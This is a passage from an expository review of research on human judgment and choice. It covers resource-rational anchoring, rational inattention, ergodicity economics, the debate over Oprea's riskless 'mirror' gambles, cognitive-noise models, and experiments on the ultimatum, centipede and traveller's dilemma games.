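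Stating problems in frequencies reduces these errors without removing them, so Gigerenzer claimed too much in the title of his 1991 paper. His criticism of the explanations was stronger, because measuring representativeness doesn't tell a researcher in advance when people will rely on it. The philosopher Peter Vranas, in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, found Gigerenzer's position less extreme than his opponents had suggested. On Vranas's reading, Gigerenzer accepts that judgments about single events can be right or wrong, but objects that researchers assumed a standard for them without arguing for it.

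### Bias as the best use of limited thought

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, offer a way to derive heuristics instead of listing them. They ask which of the mental procedures that a brain can carry out gives the best result after subtracting the cost of thinking:

best procedure h = the h that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

where E is the average over the situations a person meets. Stigler's shopper has to solve a problem like this in the shop. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, upbringing and learning have mostly solved it already, so people can simply use the procedure. This avoids most of the regress, although they concede that people may still need heuristics for choosing heuristics.

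Their best-developed example is anchoring. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, modelled estimation as a series of small adjustments from a starting number. At each step the person considers a slightly different number and is more likely to move to it the more plausible it is relative to the current one. After enough steps, the starting number no longer matters. But each step takes time, so it can be best to stop while the estimate is still biased towards the start.

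In a simplified version of the model, suppose the starting number is typically 20 units from the right answer and each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap. If the person loses one point per unit of error and one point per step, the seventh step reduces the error penalty by 1.05 points and the eighth would reduce it by 0.84, so the person should stop after seven, still 4.2 units from the right answer. If the penalty per step is two points, the person should stop after four, 8.2 units away. The model therefore predicts that anchoring increases with the penalty for time and decreases with the penalty for error.

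Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this by having people predict when a bus would leave, after seeing ten earlier departures. In some rounds people lost points for each second they took, and in some they lost points for each minute of error. Among the 24 people analysed, the time penalty cut the average adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0% of the distance between the starting number and the right answer, and the error penalty raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. In a second experiment, in which people first compared the answer with a number they were given, the time penalty again reduced adjustment, from 37.2% to 28.2%, and the error penalty increased it.

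People therefore respond to costs in the predicted direction. However, each cost had only two levels, so the results also fit a simpler account in which people switch between a quick and a slow way of estimating. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports some contrary evidence. Grogginess after waking at night did not increase anchoring, although one would expect it to make adjustment harder.

### Inattention and the logit rule

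Rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, applies similar reasoning to information. Relevant information may be freely available, but attending to it takes effort. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that rational inattention leads to the logit choice rule.

Their chooser doesn't know the values v₁, …, vₙ of the options in advance, and decides how much to find out. Let P(i) be the probability of choosing option i in a given situation, and Pᵢ the average of that probability over all situations. The cost of attention is κ times the amount of information that the choice reflects, which in each situation is the sum of P(i) ln[P(i)/Pᵢ] over the options. Someone who ignores the situation has P(i) = Pᵢ and pays nothing. If the person has found the best way to allocate attention, moving a little probability from one option to another can't help, so

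vᵢ − κ ln[P(i)/Pᵢ]

must be the same for every option that the person sometimes chooses. Solving for P(i), and making the probabilities add up to one, gives

P(i) = Pᵢe^(vᵢ/κ) / [P₁e^(v₁/κ) + … + Pₙe^(vₙ/κ)]

If the options look alike in advance, the Pᵢ are equal and cancel, leaving the logit rule with sensitivity λ = 1/κ. Choices are therefore more random when attention takes more effort. If one option usually turns out better, its Pᵢ is higher, and the person leans towards it even when it is no better this time.

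With the Pᵢ, adding an option can also make an existing one more popular, which the ordinary logit rule excludes. Suppose you can take a safe sum or a share that pays slightly more than that sum in a boom and less in a slump. Finding out whether a boom or a slump is coming isn't worth the effort, so you take the safe sum. Finding out becomes worthwhile if there is a third option that pays very well in a slump and loses heavily in a boom. You now buy the share whenever you learn that a boom is coming.

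### Whether such models can fail

Almost any choice is the best one for some cost of thinking, so a researcher who can pick the cost after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour look rational. Lieder and Griffiths's method allows this. The researcher specifies the problem, the possible mental operations and their costs, derives the best procedure, and compares it with what people do. If it fits badly, the researcher revises the assumptions and starts again.

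They reply that they are offering a method for building models, and that it is too early to know how well people use their resources. They also cite cases where people fall short. In simple perceptual tasks, people gather more information than would maximise their rewards. In planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between quality and time, and their steps matched the best strategy about 55% of the time. The method has also led to a new heuristic for choosing between gambles when one outcome is much more likely than the others. People using it look only at what each gamble pays in that outcome, and choose the first gamble that pays enough. A later experiment confirmed that people use this heuristic when it is the best strategy under the model.

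This reply works when researchers measure or vary the cost independently, as in the bus experiments. If they infer the cost from the behaviour they want to explain, we learn nothing by concluding that people make the best use of their resources.

### When wealth compounds

Ole Peters and Alexander Adamou also challenge the benchmark itself. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), they argue that averaging over possible outcomes can mislead people whose gains and losses compound. Suppose heads raises your wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. You gain 5% per toss on average, so $100 becomes $13,150 on average after 100 tosses. But one head and one tail together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so 50 of each leave you with 52 cents. A few very lucky players account for the high average, while a typical player loses about 5% per toss.

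On this view, people should maximise the long-run growth rate of their own wealth. If gambles add or subtract fixed amounts, that means maximising expected wealth. If they multiply wealth, it means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed for a different reason. In the coin game, this means staking a quarter of your wealth each round, so that your wealth grows by about 0.6% a round in the long run.

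Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, tested whether people make this switch. They analysed data from 58 people in Copenhagen, none with training in finance, mathematics or similar subjects. In one session, each of nine images added or removed a fixed number of points, from −407 to +440.5. In the other, each image multiplied the player's points by a fixed factor, from 0.427 to 2.164. After learning the images, people chose between two pairs of them 160 times per session, and a coin toss decided which image of the chosen pair took effect. Their pay depended on their final points.

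Skjold and colleagues fitted a utility function whose single parameter is 0 for someone who cares only about expected wealth and 1 for someone with logarithmic utility. The parameter should be 0 in the adding session and 1 in the multiplying session if people maximise growth, and the same in both if their attitude to risk is fixed. The estimates were 0.10 and 1.06, and all 58 people were more risk averse in the multiplying session. People who were more risk averse than others in one session also tended to be so in the other (correlation 0.44).

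This is good evidence that people adapt quickly to how their wealth changes. It is weaker evidence against expected utility, because Skjold and colleagues applied the utility function to a player's points after each round. Someone with a fixed utility function for the final payment could also take more risk in the adding session. Losing 300 points there is minor compared with the thousands that can be won or lost over 160 rounds, whereas halving your points in the multiplying session halves the final total whenever it happens.

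Economists have also objected to the theory. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) recounts Paul Samuelson's argument that no single strategy can maximise every utility function, so maximising growth is the right goal only for people whose preferences match logarithmic utility. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complained that the approach had produced few testable implications. The predicted values of 0 and 1 are testable, which partly answers that complaint. But maximising expected wealth or expected log wealth obeys the independence axiom, so the theory does not make the Allais choices rational.

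## Noise and complexity as rival explanations

Lieder and Griffiths explain biases as the best use of limited thought. A more sceptical possibility is that some well-known patterns in risky choice come from error. Gambles are hard to value, so people make mistakes, and the way experimenters ask for answers can make random mistakes look like a consistent attitude to risk.

### How random error can look like a bias

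Suppose an experimenter asks people to price a 10% chance of $25 on a scale from $0 to $25. Four in five answer $2.50, the expected value, and one in five loses concentration and picks a point at random. The random answers average $12.50, so the average price is 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50. For a 90% chance of $25, the average is 0.8 × $22.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $20.50, which is below the expected value of $22.50. The group seems to seek risk when a gain is unlikely and avoid it when a gain is likely. With losses of $25, the averages are −$4.50 and −$20.50, so these apparent risk attitudes reverse. Random answers can therefore produce the fourfold pattern without anyone weighting probabilities.

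The median price resists this kind of carelessness. In the example it stays at $2.50, because most people still give that answer.

Simonsohn explained on Data Colada in 2025 why carelessness has a different effect when people choose between two options. Suppose 70% of people truly prefer a 10% chance of $25 to a sure $2.50, and one in five chooses at random. The share who take the gamble is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. Random choices move any majority towards 50:50 but cannot create one, so carelessness can't explain why most people took the safe programme in one version of the Asian disease problem and the gamble in the other.

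### Gambles without risk

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the fourfold pattern depends on risk at all by describing each gamble as 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one box opened at random, a 90% chance of $25. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they received the contents of all the boxes divided by 100, a certain $22.50. The boxes looked the same in both versions. Because its payoff is certain, a mirror has only one right price, and anyone who misprices it can lose money.

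Each participant valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, with the two sets in random order. Ten of the 12 lotteries offered a gain or a loss of $25, with chances between 10% and 90%. For these lotteries and their mirrors, participants saw a list of sure amounts that rose by $1 a row and marked where they would switch from the lottery or mirror to the sure amount. The other two lotteries measured loss aversion by asking how large a prize X would have to be for participants to accept an even chance of winning X or losing $10, and then the same for a loss of $15. The mirror of the first gamble pays (X − 10)/2 for certain, so anyone who requires an X well above $10 turns down a sure gain.

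The 184 people in the main experiment treated mirrors much like lotteries. They overpriced the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 and underpriced the mirror of a 90% chance, and they overstated and understated the sizes of losses in the same way. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who departed further from expected value in the classic directions when valuing mirrors also tended to do so when valuing lotteries (correlation 0.62). If the patterns came from attitudes to risk, people would show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% did.

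Using four boxes instead of 100 changed the results little, which suggests that arithmetic was not the obstacle. A group of 113 students offered five times the incentives still showed both patterns in mirrors, though less strongly relative to lotteries (82% for the fourfold pattern and 54% for loss aversion). The patterns were stronger among people who answered quickly, gave inconsistent answers when a task was repeated or did badly on a short reasoning test.

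Oprea concluded that valuing a gamble takes effort, and that people fall back on rough methods whose errors follow the pattern prospect theory describes. On this view, probability weighting and loss aversion are largely mistakes, and policymakers should not treat them as preferences to respect. He allows that people may have real preferences about risk, but argues that the prices they put on lotteries are a poor guide to those preferences.

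### The dispute over the mirrors

Daniel Banki, Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed the data in 2025 and argued that the experiment had confused people. Before each of the two sets of valuations, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about how the boxes in that set would pay, and 75% got at least one of the eight wrong. Among the other 25%, the median price of a mirror was its expected value, while the median price of a lottery followed prospect theory. The data were also unusually noisy. About 21% of participants, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, put a higher price on a less likely prize, for example by valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it.

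In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the result depends on using the median. Even among people who made no mistakes on the questions, the average price of every mirror differed from its expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and individuals' tendencies in mirrors and lotteries remained strongly correlated. About 75% of the wrong prices were wrong in that direction. He also argued that the questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first and the last. Only 46% of the wrong answers to the mirror questions were consistent with mistaking a mirror for a lottery.

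Both sides' numbers can be right, because a careless minority shifts the average but not the median. The direction of the errors also doesn't show that people use a shared rule of thumb. Someone who prices a chance of winning $25 by picking at random between $0 and $25 will overprice a 10% chance 90% of the time and a 25% chance 75% of the time. Simonsohn adds that if the same people are careless in both sets of tasks, their errors in the two will be correlated.

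Oprea would count such answers as evidence for his view, since people who find a task taxing may put in little effort. The two sides agree that error can look like probability weighting and that earlier researchers paid too little attention to it, but they disagree about whether error explains the earlier results. The gap between 21% and 3% is a good reason to doubt that Oprea's participants are representative. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 figures were also medians, so a careless minority could not have produced them.

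The careful participants priced mirrors correctly but may still have made errors in pricing lotteries. Valuing a mirror takes only arithmetic. To price a lottery, you also have to work out how much the risk bothers you, which may be hard even if you know the expected value.

Two experiments that asked people to make simple choices instead of stating prices had conflicting results. Ferdinand Vieider reported in 2023 that people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. Wu reported in 2025 that people took more risk with unlikely gains than with likely ones in lotteries, and that the difference disappeared with mirrors. Only about half took the 10% lottery, so Wu's results partly support prospect theory.

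Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, objects to Oprea's logic, not his data. He argues that even if people did misprice mirrors and lotteries in the same way, this would support prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived the value function from general principles of perception, such as sensitivity to changes in brightness or temperature, and expected it to apply without risk. They also wrote that the departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". Complexity would then help explain probability weighting, not replace it. Wakker is right that prospect theory, as a description of choices, does not depend on whether those choices are mistakes, but the mirrors bear on the separate question of whether the choices reveal what people want.

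### Noise inside the mind

Woodford (2022) points out in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* that standard theory implies a person's choice is perfectly predictable once the options are known. Yet people often choose differently when they face the same pair of gambles again. In models of cognitive noise, this happens because the mind represents amounts and probabilities with random imprecision. The person in these models makes good use of those imprecise representations, unlike a careless participant.

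Suppose that the true value of a gamble is x, and that the mind registers only a signal s = x + e, where the error e is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance ν². From experience, the person expects such values to be normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves, so the probability of x given the signal is proportional to

exp[−(s − x)²/2ν² − (x − μ)²/2σ²]

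The best estimate, which for a normal distribution is also the most probable value, makes the exponent as large as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives (s − x)/ν² = (x − μ)/σ², and solving for x gives

estimate = βs + (1 − β)μ, where β = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

The error in the signal averages out over many occasions, so the average estimate is βx + (1 − β)μ. Since β is between 0 and 1, the person overestimates values below μ and underestimates values above it. This pull towards the prior mean is usually called shrinkage.

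If μ is $12.50, σ is $8 and ν is $4, then β = 64/80 = 0.8. The average price of a 10% chance of $25 is 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50, and the average price of a 90% chance is $20.50. These are the same averages as in the example with careless people, but here every person's typical price shifts, so the median moves too. Cognitive noise can therefore explain Tversky and Kahneman's medians, but carelessness cannot.

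Shrinkage also makes people more accurate overall. The average squared error is ν² = 16 for the raw signal and σ²ν²/(σ² + ν²) = 12.8 for the shrunken estimate. A person trying to be as accurate as possible with a noisy signal will therefore be biased.

Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Woodford used the same idea to explain why people avoid risk even when little is at stake. Suppose someone has no taste or distaste for risk and knows the probability p of winning exactly, but represents the logarithms of the prize X and the sure sum C with noise. Both logarithms shrink towards the same mean, which cancels out, so the person typically prefers the gamble only if ln p + β ln X is greater than β ln C. This means that

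X/C must be greater than p^(−1/β)

With an even chance and β = 0.8, the prize must be 2.38 times the sure sum instead of twice as large, so a person offered $10 for certain would need a prize of $23.80. The ratio is the same at every scale, so Rabin's argument about small stakes does not apply to the model. On its own, the model also predicts caution about unlikely gains. To explain why people overpay for them, one must also assume noise in how the mind represents the probability.

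Oprea and Woodford (2026) review the evidence for this family of models in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*. They stress that the brain adapts to its surroundings, so the biases should change with experience and with seemingly irrelevant features of the situation. In the formula, μ is higher for people who have recently seen mostly valuable gambles, so they should pay more for the same gamble, an effect that prospect theory with fixed curves does not predict.

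Other evidence suggests that noise is only part of the explanation. In three large experiments, de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues found that most people undervalue options they find complex, whereas shrinkage would make them overvalue the poor ones. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeatedly gave people the same pairs of lotteries and found that task difficulty could not explain why their choices varied. The variation was related to conflicts between striking features of the options, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, which suggests that some people vary their choices on purpose. *Noise and Bias* presents a model in which noisy calculation and simple shortcuts both contribute to the final pattern.

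### Cognitive uncertainty

If shrinkage comes from noise, people with noisier impressions should show more of it. Doubling ν to $8 in the earlier example reduces β to 0.5, and the average prices of the 10% and 90% chances become $7.50 and $17.50. Noise is hard to observe directly, so Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber ask participants after a choice how certain they are, as a percentage, that it was the best decision given their preferences and the available information. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus their answer.

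Enke and Graeber (2026) recount in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* that people who report more doubt about their answers tend to respond less to changes in probabilities, delays and other features that should matter. Oprea found that people who doubted their answers showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion more strongly, both in lotteries and in riskless "mirrors" of them. But Enke and Graeber point out that doubt is not always a sign of error, since in some tasks the doubtful people are right and the confident ones wrong.

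People's uncertainty about a choice may come more from comparing the options than from valuing each one. *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* presents a model in which two options are easier to compare when they share features or when one is close to being better in every respect. A gamble is hard to compare with a sure sum because it pays more in some cases and less in others. In the model, this difficulty produces apparent probability weighting and preference reversals.

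### Noise and the common-ratio effect

Under the logit rule, scaling down the probabilities pushes choices towards 50:50, which gave the person with square-root utility an apparent common-ratio effect without any violation of independence. It can also produce the reverse effect. If the sure sum is $15 instead of $40, its utility is 3.87, below the gamble's 5, and with λ = 2 the person takes the gamble 90% of the time. Halving both chances of winning reduces this to 76%, so the person seems to become more cautious as winning becomes less likely.

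The direction of the effect therefore depends on which gambles the experimenter picks. Allais's pattern will tend to appear in pairs where most people take the sure sum, and its opposite where most people gamble. McGranaghan and colleagues used stated values instead of choices for this reason.

Valuations avoid the problem if their errors are symmetric, because the errors then cancel out. If people's valuations drift towards the middle of a price scale, the errors are not symmetric, but comparing two valuations on the same scale removes the drift as long as it is equally strong in both.

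### Telling mistakes from preferences

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of deciding whether a choice is a mistake. In their main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure sum and a chance of $30. The sure sum was equally often $1 above and $1 below the gamble's expected value, so a risk-neutral person would take it half the time. Other tasks tested for the common-ratio effect by cutting the chances of both payments to a fifth. Riskless versions replaced the chance of $30 with a fixed payment written as a formula, such as 0.8 × $30.

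The first method is to check for misconceptions by having people fill in each option's chances and payments. The second is to ask how confident they are and to distrust choices with a confidence below 50 out of 100. The third, Oprea's, is to see whether the same pattern appears in riskless tasks. In the table, the common-ratio effect is the percentage-point fall in the share of people choosing the safer option when the chances are scaled down.

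| Method | Choices | Took the sure sum | Common-ratio effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | Correct table | 75% | 15 |
| Misconceptions | Table with errors | 67% | 8 |
| Confidence | 50 or above | 78% | 19 |
| Confidence | Below 50 | 43% | −15 |
| Riskless versions | Gambles | 76% | 17 |
| Riskless versions | Riskless tasks | 64% | 14 |

Under the first method, risk aversion and the common-ratio effect do not count as mistakes, because they are stronger among people who understood the options. Under the second, failing to show these patterns counts as a mistake. Under the third, risk aversion and the common-ratio effect both count as mistakes, because people show nearly the same patterns in choices that involve no risk.

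Checking for misconceptions misses many errors. In the riskless tasks, a quarter of the objectively wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly and only had to pick the larger of two sums.

Results from riskless tasks are misleading because some participants think the tasks involve risk. When participants filled in a table describing the options before choosing, 12% of the tables for riskless tasks described at least one option as risky. In those cases, participants chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they recognised that there was no risk.

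Bernheim and colleagues then repeated the test with 1,200 people and a presentation closer to Oprea's. Participants who answered every comprehension question correctly took the sure sum in 81% of gambles and 49% of riskless tasks, and showed a common-ratio effect only in the gambles. They were slightly more risk averse in the gambles than the other participants, who took the sure sum 75% of the time. This also counts against Oprea's suggestion that the questions mainly identify people who make little effort, which implies that participants who made no mistakes should have been less risk averse than the rest. Bernheim and colleagues' experiments did not ask people to price unlikely gains, so they are weaker evidence about the fourfold pattern.

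Confidence is hard to interpret because people may have several reasons for doubt. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 other people why they had been less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, the main reason was that the outcome of the chosen option was unpredictable. Someone can be sure that taking a good gamble was the right decision and still not know whether it will pay.

Enke and Graeber repeated this survey with 206 people and added a question for those who had given that reason. In 74% of cases where it was the main reason, people said that not knowing how much they would get made them unsure which option they preferred. About a quarter meant only that they didn't know how much they would get. So confidence seems to measure doubt about the decision, but Enke and Graeber agree that it can't reliably identify mistakes. In their example, a person doesn't know exactly how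 risk-averse they are but makes the best possible choice given that uncertainty. This person will report doubt and may show the usual anomalies, but an adviser with the same information would recommend the same choice.

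## How people play games and why they miss equilibrium

In a game, unlike a choice between gambles with stated odds, the odds depend on what another person does, and a player may care what that person gets. People can therefore miss Nash equilibrium for reasons unrelated to how they handle risk. Experimenters have run four games especially often.

### Four games

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy (2024) had Ohio State University students play it once. They earned $10 each if both cooperated and $5 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned $15 and the other $1. About 30% cooperated, in line with earlier experiments with similar payoffs.

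Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced the ultimatum game in 1982. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If not, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this offers as little as possible. The game has other Nash equilibria, such as an equal split with a responder who would refuse anything less, but a responder who cared only about money would not carry out that threat. Subgame perfection rules out such equilibria by requiring each player's plan to be optimal at every point the game could reach. In 2004 Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers.

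In the centipede game, two players take turns. On each turn, a player can either take the larger part of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reported the first experiments with it. The table shows the payoffs in that study's six-move version. The last column gives the share of games that ended at each point, based on 295 games. *Comparing Behavioural Models Using Data from Experimental Centipede Games* (Georgalos, 2019) pooled these games from four studies of students and chess players.

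| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 | 3% |
| Player 2 takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 | 12% |
| Player 1 takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 | 21% |
| Player 2 takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 | 24% |
| Player 1 takes at move 5 | $6.40 | $1.60 | 27% |
| Player 2 takes at move 6 | $3.20 | $12.80 | 9% |
| Player 2 passes at move 6 | $25.60 | $6.40 | 4% |

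We can find the equilibrium by working backward from the last move. At move 6, player 2 gets $12.80 by taking and $6.40 by passing, and so takes. Player 1 can foresee this, and so at move 5 takes $6.40 rather than passing and getting $3.20. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so player 1 should take 40 cents immediately. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, player 1 did so in 1% of McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move games, 7% of their four-move games and 15% of games with higher payoffs.

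In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim an amount without seeing the other's claim. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and a fixed amount R then passes from the higher claimant to the lower one. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) used a version in which claims could be any whole number of cents from 180 to 300. If you expect the other person to claim 300, your best claim is 299, which earns 299 + R. The other person can work this out too and claim 298, and so on down to 180. The equilibrium is 180 for any R above 1.

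Goeree and Holt asked 50 students to play once with the penalty R at 180 cents and once with R at 5 cents, with other games in between. With the large penalty, nearly 80% claimed 180 and the average claim was 201. With the small penalty, about the same share claimed 300 and the average was 280. Changing R doesn't change the equilibrium, but it moved most claims from one end of the range to the other.

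### Four sources of departure

Nash equilibrium assumes that players care only about the payoffs in the table, treat probabilities as expected utility requires, correctly predict what others will do, and choose their best response. Players can depart from equilibrium when any one of these assumptions fails, but only some of these failures violate expected utility.

| Source | What differs from the benchmark | Does it break expected utility? |
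|---|---|---|
| Concern for others' payoffs | Utility depends on what both players get | No, because utility can depend on anything |
| Distorted probabilities and losses | Decision weights replace probabilities, or losses count for more | Weights do, but loss aversion alone does not if the reference point is fixed |
| Wrong beliefs | A player misjudges what others will do | No |
| Noisy choice | A player sometimes picks a worse option | The player's preferences can obey it, but not every choice maximises it |

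### Caring about what others get

Rejecting 20% of a sum of money makes sense to someone who dislikes unequal splits. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for this. If you get x and the other player gets y, your utility is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

where α measures how much you dislike being behind and β how much you dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least zero, below 1 and no larger than α.

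The formula gives the lowest offer that a responder accepts in the ultimatum game. Set the total at 1 and let s be the responder's share. If s is below one half, the proposer is ahead by 1 − 2s, so accepting has a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting gives both players nothing and so has a utility of 0. The responder accepts if s − α(1 − 2s) is at least zero, which means that

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

A responder with an α of 0.5 accepts offers of 25% or more, one with an α of 1 accepts a third or more, and one with an α of 4 accepts 44% or more. The minimum is always below one half, so no responder rejects an equal split.

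A proposer who keeps more than half has a utility of 1 − s − β(1 − 2s). This increases with s if β is above one half, so a proposer with such a β offers an equal split. Other proposers offer only as much as they need to. Fehr and Schmidt suggested that α is 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for another 30%, 1 for another 30% and 4 for the remaining 10%. Against these responders, a proposer who cares only about money keeps 45% on average by offering a quarter (0.6 × 0.75), 60% by offering a third (0.9 × 0.67) and 56% by offering 44%. The best offer is therefore a third, so even a selfish proposer may make a generous offer. In the dictator game, where the other person can't refuse, people still give away about 28% on average, according to Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis.

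Responders also care about what the proposer could have done instead. In 2003 Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher limited proposers to two offers, one of which gave the responder two points out of ten. Responders rejected the two points 44% of the time when the alternative was an equal split, but only 9% of the time when the alternative was to offer nothing. The payoffs from accepting and rejecting were the same in both cases, so a utility function of those payoffs alone cannot explain the difference.

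The formula also allows cooperation in Healy's prisoner's dilemma. If the other player cooperates, cooperating has a utility of 10 and defecting has a utility of 15 − 14β, so anyone with a β above 0.36 prefers to cooperate. If the other player defects, cooperating has a utility of 1 − 14α and defecting has a utility of 5, so everyone prefers to defect.

Healy measured preferences directly by asking participants, for each possible pair of payoffs, what probability would make a gamble between a very good and a very bad result equally attractive. Participants also stated how likely they thought the other player was to cooperate. About 68% preferred to defect whatever the other player did. Another 20% preferred to match the other player's choice, as the formula predicts for people with a high β, and nearly 10% preferred to cooperate in either case, which the formula rules out.

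Of the 45 people who cooperated, 24 were making the best choice given their own stated preferences and beliefs. Of the other 21, 18 had reported preferences under which defecting was always better. Healy suggests that these people value the act of cooperating, apart from its outcome. If so, a utility function based only on payoffs leaves out something they care about, even if it includes the other player's money.

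### Wrong beliefs and noise

Wrong beliefs seem to explain high claims in the small-penalty traveller's dilemma, since people who expect others to claim a lot should claim a lot themselves. But beliefs can't explain a claim of exactly 300, because 299 pays at least as much whatever the other person claims.

The size of the penalty, R, matters if people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Suppose the other person claims 280. With R at 5, the best reply is 279, which pays 284 cents, while a claim of 300 pays 275, so claiming far too much costs 9 cents. With R at 180, the same two claims pay 459 and 100 cents, so the mistake costs 359. Once some people make high claims, high claims also become better replies, so small errors can push everyone's claims up. Quantal response equilibrium builds on this idea.

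Other experiments measure how far people trust each other's reasoning. In 2015 Terri Kneeland linked players in a ring. One player had a best action whatever the others did, the next needed only to predict that player's choice, and so on. She found that 93% of people chose their own best action when they had one, but only 71% also acted as if they expected others to do the same.

People who correctly predict an opponent's move don't always reply sensibly. In one of Healy's games, two players had to agree on one of two outcomes, but each preferred a different one. Many chose their own favourite even though they were nearly certain the other player would do the same, which left both worse off. When one player moved first, the other almost always went along. In a different game, many people were confident that their opponent would make the obvious choice but did not choose the best reply, perhaps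 because it risked a low payoff. People who chose irrationally in one of Healy's games were no more likely to do so in another, so these mistakes probably have different causes.

*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) concludes that payoff-sensitive errors and limited reasoning about others are separate phenomena. Models that included both predicted play better than models with only one.

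### Four explanations for one move

The centipede game shows how hard it is to identify the source of a departure from choices alone. Suppose player 1 passes at move 5 instead of taking $6.40. If player 2 then takes, player 1 gets $3.20, and if player 2 passes, $25.60. Suppose the chance that player 2 will pass is 10%, so that passing is worth $5.44 on average. Each of the four sources can explain player 1's choice:

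- **Concern for others.** Even if player 2 is certain to take, passing costs player 1 $3.20 and gives player 2 an extra $11.20. Player 1 passes if a dollar for player 2 is worth more than 29 cents of their own.
- **Distorted probabilities.** With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve, a 10% chance has a weight of 0.186. Ignoring the curve of the value function, passing is then worth $3.20 + 0.186 × $22.40 = $7.37.
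- **Wrong beliefs.** If player 1 thinks the chance is 20%, passing seems to be worth $7.68.
- **Noise.** Under the logit rule with λ = 1 and payoffs in dollars, player 1 passes 28% of the time despite knowing that taking is better.

Player 1 may also be making no mistake. In Georgalos's pooled data, player 2 passed in 11 of the 37 games that reached move 6, or 30%. At that rate, passing at move 5 earns player 1 $9.86 on average. A player who knew this rate and wanted to maximize average earnings would have passed, but player 1 took in 80 of 117 games. Risk aversion could explain this, since a player with logarithmic utility would still take.

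McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results by supposing that a small share of players are altruists who always pass. Selfish players then have a reason to pass early on, because the other player may be an altruist and because passing makes them look like altruists themselves. Ho and Su (2010), in *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games*, object that no single share of altruists fits the data, in which most games end in the middle. If the share is very small, the model predicts that most games end at the start, and if it is above one in seven, that all games reach the last move.

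Ho and Su also reject inequality aversion as an explanation. At move 6, Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives player 2 a utility of 12.80 − 9.60β for taking and 6.40 − 19.20α for passing. Since β is no larger than α, taking is always better. Players who passed at that move must have wanted something other than equality, such as a larger total.

Georgalos compared five models, all of which allow for noise, on the 295 games. The table gives two measures of their performance. The first is the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better. The second is how well each model predicted each of five sets of games after being fitted to the other four, and values closer to zero are better.

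| Model | Fit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with noise | 1,185 | −567 |
| The same, with a few altruists | 1,125 | −507 |
| Weighted probabilities | 1,126 | −517 |
| Weighted probabilities and curved utility | 1,042 | −478 |
| Level-k (limited steps of reasoning) | 1,045 | −488 |

Georgalos concludes that departures from expected utility explain play better than limited reasoning or altruism, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. He didn't test curved utility without weighted probabilities, and curved utility accounts for most of the winning model's improvement. Level-k, a model of limited reasoning, also predicted play better in three of the five sets of games.

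Changing the payoffs is more informative. Healy ran three versions of the game, with different participants in each, and measured their preferences and beliefs in the last two of four rounds. In one version, a player who passed risked losing $1 for a chance to gain $5, and the other player gained $6. In another, a player who passed risked $2 to gain $1. In the third, whoever took got nearly everything.

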